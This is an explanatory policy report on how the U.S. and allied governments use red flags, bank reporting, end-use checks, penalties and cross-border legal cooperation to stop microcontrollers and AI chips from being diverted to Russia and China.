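A company that exports a restricted item without the necessary license can face an American civil penalty even for an honest mistake. The company's knowledge matters more when the item needs no license for the destination on the papers. In the hypothetical consignment, American law lets the distributor sell the 10,000 microcontrollers to a trading company in the transit country unless it knows that they are going on to Russia. Knowledge also helps separate civil from criminal cases. BIS handles the civil ones, and the Department of Justice takes those with evidence of willful or knowing misconduct, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an early 2026 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

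The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If the distributor's sales manager noticed that the payment came from a stranger's account and told the staff not to ask about it, a court could treat that as knowledge. A manager who asked, got a plausible answer and confirmed it with the appliance factory would be in a much better position, even if the answer later proved false.

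Ignoring a red flag is therefore evidence of what a company knew, and not usually an offense in itself. The distributor would have broken no American export rule by skipping the checks if the microcontrollers really went into washing machines, but if they went into drones, prosecutors could use the flag to argue that the distributor had known enough to be liable.

The regulations don't say what percentage counts as "high". The same standard applies in American anti-bribery law, where authorities have punished companies that ignored the risk that a middleman would pass on a payment as a bribe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*. The standard also lets companies defend a plan that concentrates limited compliance staff on the greatest risks.

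BIS can make companies aware of a higher probability of diversion by telling them what it knows. It sends some exporters "red flag" letters about particular customers, and in July 2024 it linked its advice on those letters to the high-probability standard. Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* reports that BIS also recommended checking buyers against the Trade Integrity Project's website, which monitors military and dual-use trade with Russia.

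In May 2025 BIS went further and told the whole industry that the design and production of certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, had probably broken American rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described this as giving industry BIS's own knowledge. A letter is still stronger evidence than a public notice, because a company can hardly deny receiving a letter addressed to it, whereas prosecutors would have to connect a public notice to the people who approved the sale.

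### The E5's patterns and checks

Before issuing their joint guidance in September 2023, the E5 governments reviewed export data for the nine most sensitive customs codes. They found three worrying patterns among importers outside the Global Export Control Coalition, as WTTL reported:

- The company received no exports before 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion.
- The company received exports before that date, but none under the nine codes.
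- The company already received goods under the nine codes, and the amount rose sharply after the invasion.

Together, these patterns cover almost every importer of such goods outside the coalition, except those that have bought them at a steady rate since before the war. An honest, fast-growing electronics firm in India, for example, would match at least one. The patterns can help an exporter decide which buyers to question, but they are poor grounds for refusing a sale.

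For new trading customers outside the coalition, the governments urged exporters to find out when the company was incorporated and whether its line of business fits the order. They also advised checking the address and website, and looking more closely at a company that operates from a home or has no website. For existing customers, they advised watching for unusual jumps in the volume or value of orders and asking for more information about the end use.

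BIS issued its own guidance at the same time, according to National Law Review's *Five Eyes on Sanction Enforcement* (2023). The joint guidance concentrates on changes since February 2022, while BIS wanted a fuller customer profile and a written promise to comply with American controls, at least for goods under the nine codes. BIS supplied a two-page form for both. A refusal to sign is a warning sign, and a false signature may help investigators later, though the form doesn't prevent a dishonest buyer from signing. National Law Review expected that if goods were diverted, the authorities might count a failure to take these steps against the company.

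### Nine red flags and one order

The joint guidance also lists nine red flags. Suppose the invented trading company ordered the 10,000 microcontrollers in October 2023, four months after it registered. It offered the market price, named the appliance factory as the end user and did not appear on a sanctions list. The payment came from another firm's account.

| Red flag | Does the order raise it? |
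|---|---|
| 1. A company incorporated after 24 February 2022 and based outside the coalition pays for military or dual-use goods | Possibly; the buyer is new, but the distributor would need to check the age of the firm that paid |
| 2. A new customer outside the coalition, incorporated after that date, trades in goods under the nine codes | Yes |
| 3. An existing customer that received no such goods before the invasion now ships them to known transshipment points | No, because the customer is new |
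| 4. An existing customer outside the five countries sharply increases its orders under the nine codes | No, because there are no earlier orders |
| 5. A customer lacks or withholds details of banks, shippers, end users or owners | Not yet; it depends how the company explains the payment |
| 6. One end user's foreign account makes small payments to several suppliers of similar goods | The distributor can't tell, but a bank might |
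| 7. The final recipient is a business that would not normally use the goods, such as a mail center or logistics company | Possibly, if the papers name the trading company as the final recipient |
| 8. The customer pays far more than the market price | No |
| 9. The customer's name or address resembles one on a sanctions list in any of the five countries | No |

Only one flag clearly applies, and many honest start-ups would raise it too. The governments cautioned that no single flag is proof, according to Global Affairs Canada. The flag is useful because it gives the distributor a reason to check the end user. If someone looks up the factory's number independently and calls, its staff will say they ordered nothing. That call takes a few minutes and would end the sale before the CBSA had to look for the crate.

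A careful smuggler could avoid the second flag by buying a dormant company registered in 2015, or get through the telephone call by paying someone at the factory to vouch for the order. A company's founding date is also becoming less useful as a warning sign. When the guidance came out, a company founded since the invasion was at most 19 months old. By December 2026, it could be nearly five years old, with a warehouse, employees and many lawful customers.

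### Key terms for banks

A bank is better placed than any one distributor to notice the sixth flag, because it can see payments to several suppliers. American financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if they know, suspect or have good reason to suspect that a transaction is part of a scheme to break federal law, according to *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Suspicion is a lower bar than awareness of a high probability, so a bank may have to report a payment for a sale that the exporter could still lawfully make.

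Banks file millions of these reports a year about every kind of financial crime. To find the few that concern export controls, FinCEN and BIS gave banks key terms to enter on the form. The first, "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS", is for suspected evasion connected with Russia. It came with a June 2022 alert that listed 22 red flags, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*. The agencies' second Russia alert, issued in May 2023, introduced the nine codes.

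In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS added the term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for reporting export control evasion unrelated to Russia. FinCEN listed advanced semiconductors among investigators' priority technologies, so this is the natural term for reporting a suspicious payment for AI chips bound for China. A bank that can't tell which term applies should use both, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN and BIS Joint Notice Highlights New Export Evasion Key*.

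By December 2024, BIS analysts had reviewed over 1,400 reports with one of these terms and acted on more than 160, according to Axelrod. For each of those, they sent a new lead to enforcement agents, advanced an existing case or prepared an addition to the Entity List. That is about one report in nine, which seems respectable for tips from people who never see the goods. However, the figure measures how many reports BIS acted on, not how many were right. Some leads will have come to nothing, and a bureau with 150 agents may have set aside sound reports. Axelrod did not say how many reports concerned chips, or how many involved Russia rather than other countries.

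The reports also help officials write better alerts. In September 2023, FinCEN published an analysis of Russian procurement that drew on banks' filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Analysis Reveals Patterns*. But unless a bank finances the trade and receives the invoice and shipping papers, it may see only who paid, who received the money and how much. American law also forbids the bank to tell the people involved that it has filed a report. The distributor in the invented case could therefore keep selling to the trading company for months after the bank became suspicious.

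FinCEN still relies on key terms, and in May 2026 it gave banks a new one for evasion by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). No known FinCEN alert is devoted to AI chips.

### The G7 guidance of September 2024

*Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion*, published by the G7's enforcement sub-group in September 2024, addresses everyone in the supply chain, including manufacturers, resellers, freight forwarders, warehouse operators and customs brokers. Many of its red flags concern the route and the paperwork, which these businesses see but the original seller often does not. For example, a forwarder may receive new shipping instructions that the exporter knows nothing about, and a customs broker may notice that the goods' HS code changed between leaving one country and entering the next.

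Other flags take some investigation to find. A customer may have removed links to Russia from its website since 2022, or may claim to be in a third country while hosting its site from a Russian internet address. Some companies export once and then disappear from trade.

The G7 members also set out what a company should do when it notices a flag. It should check the parties' names and addresses against sanctions lists separately, because a newly registered company may not be listed even if its address is. By the end of 2024, BIS had put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List. Axelrod said hundreds of shell companies at those addresses had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. After checking the lists, the company should ask further questions and consider whether the flag has an innocent explanation. If it still has reason for concern, it should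 refrain from the transaction and inform the authorities.

### AI chips, data centers and cloud providers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) lists eleven red flags for AI chips, several of which adapt the Russia-related ones to a new date. For example, a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the American controls began, deserves a closer look. BIS applied many of the flags to customers inside the United States as well as abroad, whereas the E5's three patterns concern only importers outside the coalition.

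Two flags have no close equivalent in the Russia guidance:

- **Data centers.** The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- **Cloud providers.** A company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The data center flag is useful because a site's power supply is hard to fake and limits how many chips it can run. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A site with a 500-kilowatt supply could run about 330 chips, so an order for 2,000 would need an explanation. No such test exists for microcontrollers. BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. On the same assumption, 10 megawatts would power about 6,700 chips. BIS recommended written confirmation from the data center, and preferably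 a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor.

Adequate power is weaker evidence that the chips will stay where they are, since a real data center can also resell servers. It also doesn't show who will use the chips remotely. The cloud flag addresses remote use, but it depends on the provider knowing who its customers are and who owns those customers.

BIS tied this advice to the knowledge standard. A supplier may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS told exporters they may not "self-blind" to avoid the requirement. It also warned foreign companies that it could put them on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no American rule.

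Several prosecutions involve conduct that matches the red flags. Prosecutors alleged that two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, sent AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster. The defendants had founded the company 20 days after the license requirement took effect. Prosecutors also alleged that the papers named freight forwarders as the final recipients and that a company in China that was not one of the listed buyers paid about $1 million. In another case, the alleged chip buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor.

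A third investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, concerned at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Members of the network allegedly used straw buyers to make the chips appear to be for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. They replaced the manufacturer's labels at American warehouses and described the goods as "adapters". A seller who checked only foreign customers could have missed the scheme.

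These cases are weaker evidence for the red flags than they may seem. BIS wrote the list in response to schemes it had already identified, which partly explains why the flags match conduct from 2022 to 2025 so well. The cases also don't show how many lawful buyers raise the same flags.

In November 2026, BIS replaced some of this advice with a rule. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had also issued guidance on Chinese-owned firms in May.

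### No allied equivalent

BIS is the only agency named on the May 2025 guidance, and no allied government is known to have co-signed it or published its own list of red flags for AI chips. BIS's catalog of industry guidance includes papers from the E5 and the G7 on Russia, but none from either group on AI chips.

In April 2025, Singapore warned companies not to use the country to evade other countries' controls on semiconductors and AI technology. WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) called the warning unprecedented. British guidance on evasion, which the government updated in March 2026, remains specific to Russia. However, the UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion and circumvention* (2025) suggests that much of the advice also suits sanctions on countries such as Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

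The allies have a practical reason to hold back from issuing alerts, since many of the sales that worry US officials break no allied rule. If Britain issued an alert about cloud customers with Chinese parent companies, a London company would not know which British law it had to follow. Britain could still use an alert to inform British companies about the American rules, which may apply to them when they resell American chips.

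### False alarms

Like automated screens of customs data, red flags produce mostly false alarms because diversion is so rare. Suppose exporters send 100,000 shipments a year, buyers divert 500 of them, and a flag catches 80 percent of the diverted shipments but wrongly marks 5 percent of the rest. The flag would produce 400 true alarms and 4,975 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right. If each alarm took two hours to check, companies would spend 10,750 hours a year on them, about what six full-time employees work.

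The numbers in the table are invented too, and show how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, as above | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| The flag ages and wrongly marks 15 percent of honest shipments | 400 | 14,925 | 3% |
| A second, independent check of the flagged shipments, as accurate as the first | 320 | 249 | 56% |
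| AI servers: 2,000 shipments, 100 of them diverted | 80 | 95 | 46% |

The second row shows what could happen to a flag for companies founded after February 2022 as more honest companies are founded after that date. The third shows why a call to the factory is worth making, although the two checks together miss 180 of the 500 diverted shipments. The same flag works much better in the last row because buyers divert a larger share of a smaller trade. Nobody knows the true share for AI servers. If it is close to 5 percent, red flags are better suited to AI servers than to the cheap components for which the E5 first published its list.

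### Who should watch the customer

Critics complain that governments are making companies do more of the policing while giving them less help. In September 2026, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reported that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. During Axelrod's three years, by contrast, BIS contacted nearly 6,000 companies, which he called an all-time high. In November 2026, Powers proposed four steps to keep compliance manageable.

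Officials reply that companies see the customer before the government does. Axelrod called the private sector "our frontline defense" when the E5 guidance came out, and argued in 2024 that by the time BIS pursues a violation, the technology has typically already gone where it shouldn't. BIS also has too few agents to examine the buyer of every export.

Companies seem to respond to pressure. After BIS announced that it would treat a deliberate failure to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, companies disclosed nearly 70 percent more significant violations over the next 18 months than in the 18 months before. Some of that increase may reflect the many new controls on Russia and China, which created more rules that companies could violate.

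The officials are right that sellers must do the first check, but that is a poor reason to cut outreach. A distributor can see that its customer is four months old, but not that the same customer placed identical orders with three competitors or that an American officer found its office empty. BIS may know both, and it can send a red flag letter with very little effort. Without such help, a large chipmaker can hire more compliance staff, but a small distributor may stop selling to whole regions. Honest buyers there would lose a supplier, and dishonest ones would look for a less careful seller.

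## Inspections abroad and the staff to carry them out

BIS can warn a distributor about an empty office only if someone has visited it. In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the party listed in its paperwork. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. It made only 54 of them before shipment, when it could still refuse a license if the buyer was not genuine, and the other 1,786 after the goods had shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for each check made before shipment.

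### From a shipping record to a watch list

In the invented case, the trading company that ordered 10,000 microcontrollers in Ontario had earlier bought the same chips in Texas, and an officer had found its office empty. That visit would have followed the five steps in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus:

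1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky sales, picks the Texas one and asks a supervisor to approve a check.
2. The specialist notifies the host government, the company or both. An export control officer, who works for BIS at an embassy or consulate abroad, arranges the visit.
3. The officer goes to the address, asks to see the chips and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.
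4. The officer writes a report and recommends a rating, and the supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and may open an investigative lead or propose a public listing.

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods as the license and the regulations allow. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. An empty office normally counts as unverified, because the officer found nobody to question and can't tell where the chips went.

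Officers made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, and argued that the failure rate of almost 20 percent showed the checks were effective. The checks did identify many doubtful buyers, but specialists had chosen these shipments because they looked risky, so the rate is weak evidence of how common diversion is. Most of the failures were unverified checks, which officers had been unable to complete.

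The auditors found that BIS often did too little after a check had a bad result. Specialists were required to put every unverified company on the watch list, but they left off 15 and added 19 others only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. The watch list flags companies that appear in license applications, so it does little to stop sales of microcontrollers that need no license. The public Unverified List is more useful for those sales, because an exporter must get a signed statement from a listed company before selling to it. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a public listing. In one case, an officer found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone, and recommended listing it. Nobody at BIS nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

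Specialists also selected shipments inconsistently. One searched sales from the past 12 months, while another went back five years, even though microcontrollers sold that long ago could already be installed in washing machines across the country. The specialists sifted millions of records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. BIS could not find any supporting documents, including the officer's report, for seven of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed.

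A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found similar problems in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 post-shipment checks there over five years. Officers never carried out 23 of them, covering goods worth $1.75 million, and managers learned this only from the auditors. Another 76 stayed open past BIS's own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action, saying that checks are only one part of its enforcement work.

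### What a visit can prove

A successful check shows that the goods were in a particular place on a particular day. This is most useful for large equipment with serial numbers. Suppose a data center in Malaysia should have 2,000 AI servers but has secretly sold 100 of them. An officer picks 45 serial numbers at random from the maker's records and asks to see those machines. Each has a 95 percent chance of still being there, so the chance that all 45 are there is 0.95 to the 45th power, or about 10 percent. The officer therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. This works only if the operator doesn't know the numbers in advance and can't pass off other machines as the missing ones.

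Microcontrollers are harder to check because a legitimate factory will already have soldered most of them into its products. The officer can compare the factory's purchases with its output, but a manager could falsify the production records.

No visit can show where the goods will be next month. The operator may know the officer is coming, and can sell the servers the day after the visit. A second visit at short notice would provide much stronger evidence, but the host government would have to agree to it.

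A site visit can't reveal whether chips are being used remotely. BIS's November 2026 rule covers some remote use, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), but to enforce it BIS will need the data center's customer records as well as a site visit.

### When a government blocks the visit

Axelrod said in 2023 that governments such as Canada's generally welcomed end-use checks because they wanted their companies to keep receiving American goods. China was the main exception among large buyers of chips. BIS went more than two years without a successful check there, until late 2022.

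Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains a policy that BIS introduced on 7 October 2022 for governments that block checks on companies. A government has 60 days to allow a check after BIS requests it. If it doesn't, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List.

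BIS amended its regulations the same day so that a foreign government's "sustained and deliberate prevention" of a check could justify adding a party to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). It also put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List, including the memory chipmaker YMTC. Torres Trade Law pointed out that BIS did not identify which parties it had listed because of their government's obstruction. Outsiders therefore could not be sure which ones faced the new deadline.

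The policy punishes companies when their government keeps inspectors out. This is unfair to honest companies, but it gives them a strong reason to ask their government to let the inspectors in.

The early results in China were good. BIS completed successful checks there soon after the policy took effect, and in December 2022 it removed 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List. It approved 238 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the policy, up from 62 in fiscal 2022. Part of the increase probably came from China reopening its borders in January 2023 after the pandemic. The December removals are better evidence for the policy because they came before the reopening. Even in fiscal 2023, BIS selected only about one in 8,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check.

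The policy had much less effect on Russia. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had repeatedly failed to schedule checks. BIS was already refusing licenses to send controlled goods to Russia, so the listing changed little for them.

The threat should work well on countries that want AI chips, since a data center in Malaysia or the Gulf may have no equally good supplier outside the United States. But it depends on whether BIS is willing to use the Entity List. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in late July, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the list since 9 October 2025. She also cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the law firm Miller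 & Chevalier also counted no additions in the first half of 2026 in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A government stalling a check that spring had some reason to doubt that BIS would add its companies to the list.

### From 11 officers abroad to 25

In December 2024, Axelrod reported that BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places: long-standing posts in Beijing, Hong Kong, Frankfurt, Singapore, Istanbul, New Delhi and Dubai, and recently added ones in Taiwan and Finland. The 32 million dual-use exports of 2021 would come to about 2.9 million per officer.

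BIS objects to comparing the number of checks with total exports, because most exports either fall outside its authority or pose little risk. The officers' workload is a fairer measure. In fiscal 2025 they carried out roughly 1,600 checks, about 88 percent of the total. With 11 or 12 officers in post, that is about 140 each, or nearly three a week. Many officers cover several countries, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), so travel and paperwork must take up much of their week.

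BIS can also send agents from the United States to countries that its officers don't cover, but these agents are already busy at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

Peters, the head of enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that his branch's resources were "spread thin". The branch had received $87 million in fiscal 2025, and the president had proposed a 123 percent increase, to about $194 million. Congress agreed to a smaller rise. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement budget for fiscal 2026 was $122 million, up 40 percent. He asked for far more for fiscal 2027.

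| | Late 2024 | 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (fiscal 2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement staff | About 150 agents and 40 analysts | 299 positions | 669 positions |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 11 officers and an analyst in Ottawa | 25 officials | 65 officials |
| Dual-use exports, at the 2021 level, per person abroad | 2.7 million | 1.3 million | 0.5 million |

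The staff figures are not fully comparable. The 299 positions probably include managers and support staff, and some may be vacant because BIS began hiring only after Congress raised its budget. In June 2025, BIS had 12 officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so the increase abroad is large even if some of the 25 posts were still empty.

The fiscal 2027 budget request would pay for 290 more agents at home and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reported that the administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million. Congress may provide less, as it did the previous year, when the administration requested $303 million and Congress provided about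 two-fifths of the proposed increase.

It is also hard to say how many inspectors would be enough. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. When the Commerce Department's auditors recommended that BIS estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush their visits. That worry is reasonable, but BIS could estimate the need without setting a quota for each officer.

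Checking AI servers might take fewer inspectors than the export totals suggest. If 200 data centers outside the United States held most of the controlled chips, BIS could visit each one every quarter with 800 checks a year, fewer than half the number it made in fiscal 2025. It could not visit the thousands of companies that buy microcontrollers that often.

A law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

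### Fines and their ceiling

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The fixed amount is the higher limit for any sale below about $187,000. The maximum fine would be more than nine times the value of the hypothetical $40,000 consignment, but only twice the value of a large order of AI servers. If a smuggler makes a 30 percent profit on the servers, that fine cancels the expected gain only when the chance of having to pay it is at least 15 percent. The risk of prison changes this calculation only for people American prosecutors can reach.

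Peters called the financial penalties too low to deter violators. A bill announced in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the limits to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. On the same assumptions, a 7.5 percent chance of paying the fine would then be enough to cancel the smuggler's gain. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). CSIS reported that legislation to raise fines was still pending that September.

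BIS has imposed some very large penalties under the existing limits.

| Company | Date | Civil penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | $300 million | Shipped millions of hard drives to Huawei |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | $95 million | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that was using another name |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $252 million | Sent chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a company on the Entity List |
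| Bosch | June 2026 | About $36 million | Supplied sensors and software to Huawei without American licenses |

These cases are better evidence about compliance at large companies than about smuggling. As Miller & Chevalier explain, staff at Applied Materials used a legal test that isn't in the export regulations, and Bosch's small American export control team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. Both companies could pay their penalties, but a front company in Hong Kong can close before BIS finishes its investigation, leaving nobody to fine.

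BIS reported that its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase looks so large partly because 2024 was a low year. In 2023, the Seagate penalty alone was $300 million. Cadence accounted for almost nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, and enforcement brought in far more than its budget in fiscal 2025. But the next year's income could easily be much lower, because so much of the total depends on one or two cases.

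BIS investigations also led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. These covered much more than chips, and included people who sent guns to Mexico and one who filed false export papers for a stolen-car ring. An investigation generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and had closed only seven when the auditors looked. Many results from the first years of the war are therefore only now due.

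### What the other four governments add

In 2025 HMRC made about three-quarters as many seizures of strategic goods as BIS reported for the fiscal year. The two agencies count different things, but a partner working on that scale clearly adds capacity. The partners have done much less in court. Britain convicted one company in three years, and Canada brought its first prosecution under the Russia regulations only in 2025, while BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in one year.

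The four partners mainly add capacity at their own borders, where BIS has no power to inspect or stop shipments, however many agents it sends. This helps most with ordinary chips bound for Russia, because distributors in all five countries sell these chips and all five governments ban their export to Russia.

End-use checks depend much more on the United States, and its partners gain more from them than they contribute. In 2024, BIS had export control officers in nine places, none of them in another E5 country. The officers work in or near the places where goods change hands on the way to Russia or China, and BIS can share their findings with its partners. Axelrod told a Canadian audience that each new post would help protect Canadian exports as well as American ones. New Zealand also benefits, because its own licensing team does not usually verify what exporters say about end use.

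The five partner governments could contribute more by sharing inspection visits. BIS and the CBSA planned in 2023 to coordinate which shipments they checked before and after export. The five could go further by letting a British or Australian official in Southeast Asia inspect a data center for the whole group, so that an American officer didn't have to fly in. BIS would have to share the serial numbers, and the host government would still have to agree. An inspector from the host country could return every month at much lower cost, but would need a reason under local law to check where the servers went.

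## Enforcement where countries' laws differ

An agency can normally punish only breaches of its own country's rules, so an inspector needs a basis in local law to ask where servers went. A government has some freedom to make laws about conduct abroad, especially when its own companies or goods are involved, but almost none to enforce them there. An American agent who seized a server in Penang without Malaysia's consent could face arrest. So although the United States claims authority over chips nearly everywhere, it depends on other governments to search warehouses and arrest suspects abroad.

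### How far American rules reach

American export law still applies to goods after they leave the United States, and the foreign direct product rule extends this authority to goods made abroad. According to CSIS, the rule can cover an item that is the direct product of American technology or software, or one made with equipment that was itself such a product. Nvidia's AI chips, which are designed in California and made in Taiwan, are an example. In December 2024 BIS widened the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. BIS counted chips made with American machines as American-origin, so CSIS concluded that effectively every chip in the world qualifies.

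Such a broad claim is easy to resent, but companies can avoid narrower controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licenses for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods, so its firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal. An American chip designer can't avoid the controls on China by having its chips made in Taiwan, because the controls still apply to those chips.

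If someone abroad ignores American export rules, American officials can act only against what they can reach, such as a company's American branch or bank account, its access to American suppliers, or a suspect who travels to the United States or a country willing to extradite him. They can add a company to the Entity List without foreign help, but a broker in Shenzhen who already has the servers loses little when they do.

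### When the conduct must be a crime in both countries

Extradition treaties normally require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Many legal assistance treaties also let a government refuse help if this requirement isn't met, especially when the request involves a search or seizure. Courts generally compare the conduct rather than the names of the offenses, so it doesn't matter if one country calls it smuggling and the other a sanctions breach.

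The condition rarely causes trouble within the E5 when chips are going to Russia, because all five countries forbid that trade.

Cases involving AI servers are harder to pursue. Suppose a broker in a country with no chip controls on China buys 50 servers from an American maker and resells them to Shenzhen. American prosecutors can charge the broker with reexporting without a license, but the broker's own country has no such offense, so a judge there may refuse to order a search of the broker's office. If the broker also falsely promised the maker in writing that the servers would stay in a local data center, prosecutors can base their request on that lie, because lying to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere.

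Extraditing a broker for fraud has limits. The country that hands over the suspect usually allows a trial only for the offenses it approved, so prosecutors may have to drop the export charge. If the broker never said anything false because the seller never asked, extradition may be impossible. The written promises that BIS urges exporters to collect are therefore useful even when the buyer is lying, because they can turn a breach of American rules into an offense that a foreign court recognizes.

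Even without meeting the condition, agencies can pass on a tip if their secrecy laws allow it, or visit a company that agrees to let them in.

### Why allies hold back

The United States wrote its chip controls on China largely alone, while most allied export control systems are based on the older supplier groups. One of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can take up to three years to add an item, according to CSIS, and its founding document bars measures aimed at any particular state. By acting alone, the United States avoided both problems, but an allied customs service may now have to explain to its own exporters why it should enforce a rule their government never adopted.

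Enforcement also costs allies money and risks Chinese retaliation. Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the American controls. China's ambassador to the Netherlands told an interviewer that China "won't just swallow this".

Governments also worry about precedent. A government that routinely enforced American export rules on its own territory would find it harder to refuse to enforce China's. China has given itself powers similar to those of the United States, including controls that apply outside its borders and, since October 2024, an equivalent of the Entity List. The EU forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it has not done this for chip controls.

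The best American reply is that nobody has to buy American chips, and a buyer who signs a promise about their use has accepted the terms. That is a good argument against the buyer, but it does not oblige the buyer's government to enforce the promise.

### Allied powers compared

In March 2025 CSIS compared the legal powers of the main allied chip economies with those of the United States. All of them apply the control lists of the older supplier groups, but their other powers differ.

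| Jurisdiction | Controls on items outside the shared lists | Restrictions on named buyers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cannot require members to control semiconductor technology | None in export control law; it has to use sanctions |
| Netherlands | Can add items for public security, and did so for chipmaking equipment in June 2023 | None beyond sanctions |
| Germany | Has the same power under EU law | None beyond sanctions |
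| Japan | Added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| South Korea | Can add items | Has the power, but a narrower one than the United States |
| Taiwan | Can add items; partly restricts advanced chip technology for China as a whole | Has the power, but a narrower one than the United States |

In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, so CSIS's finding that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese chip firms in this way is out of date. Japan tightened its catch-all controls that October, a change that helps mainly with goods that pass through trusted countries.

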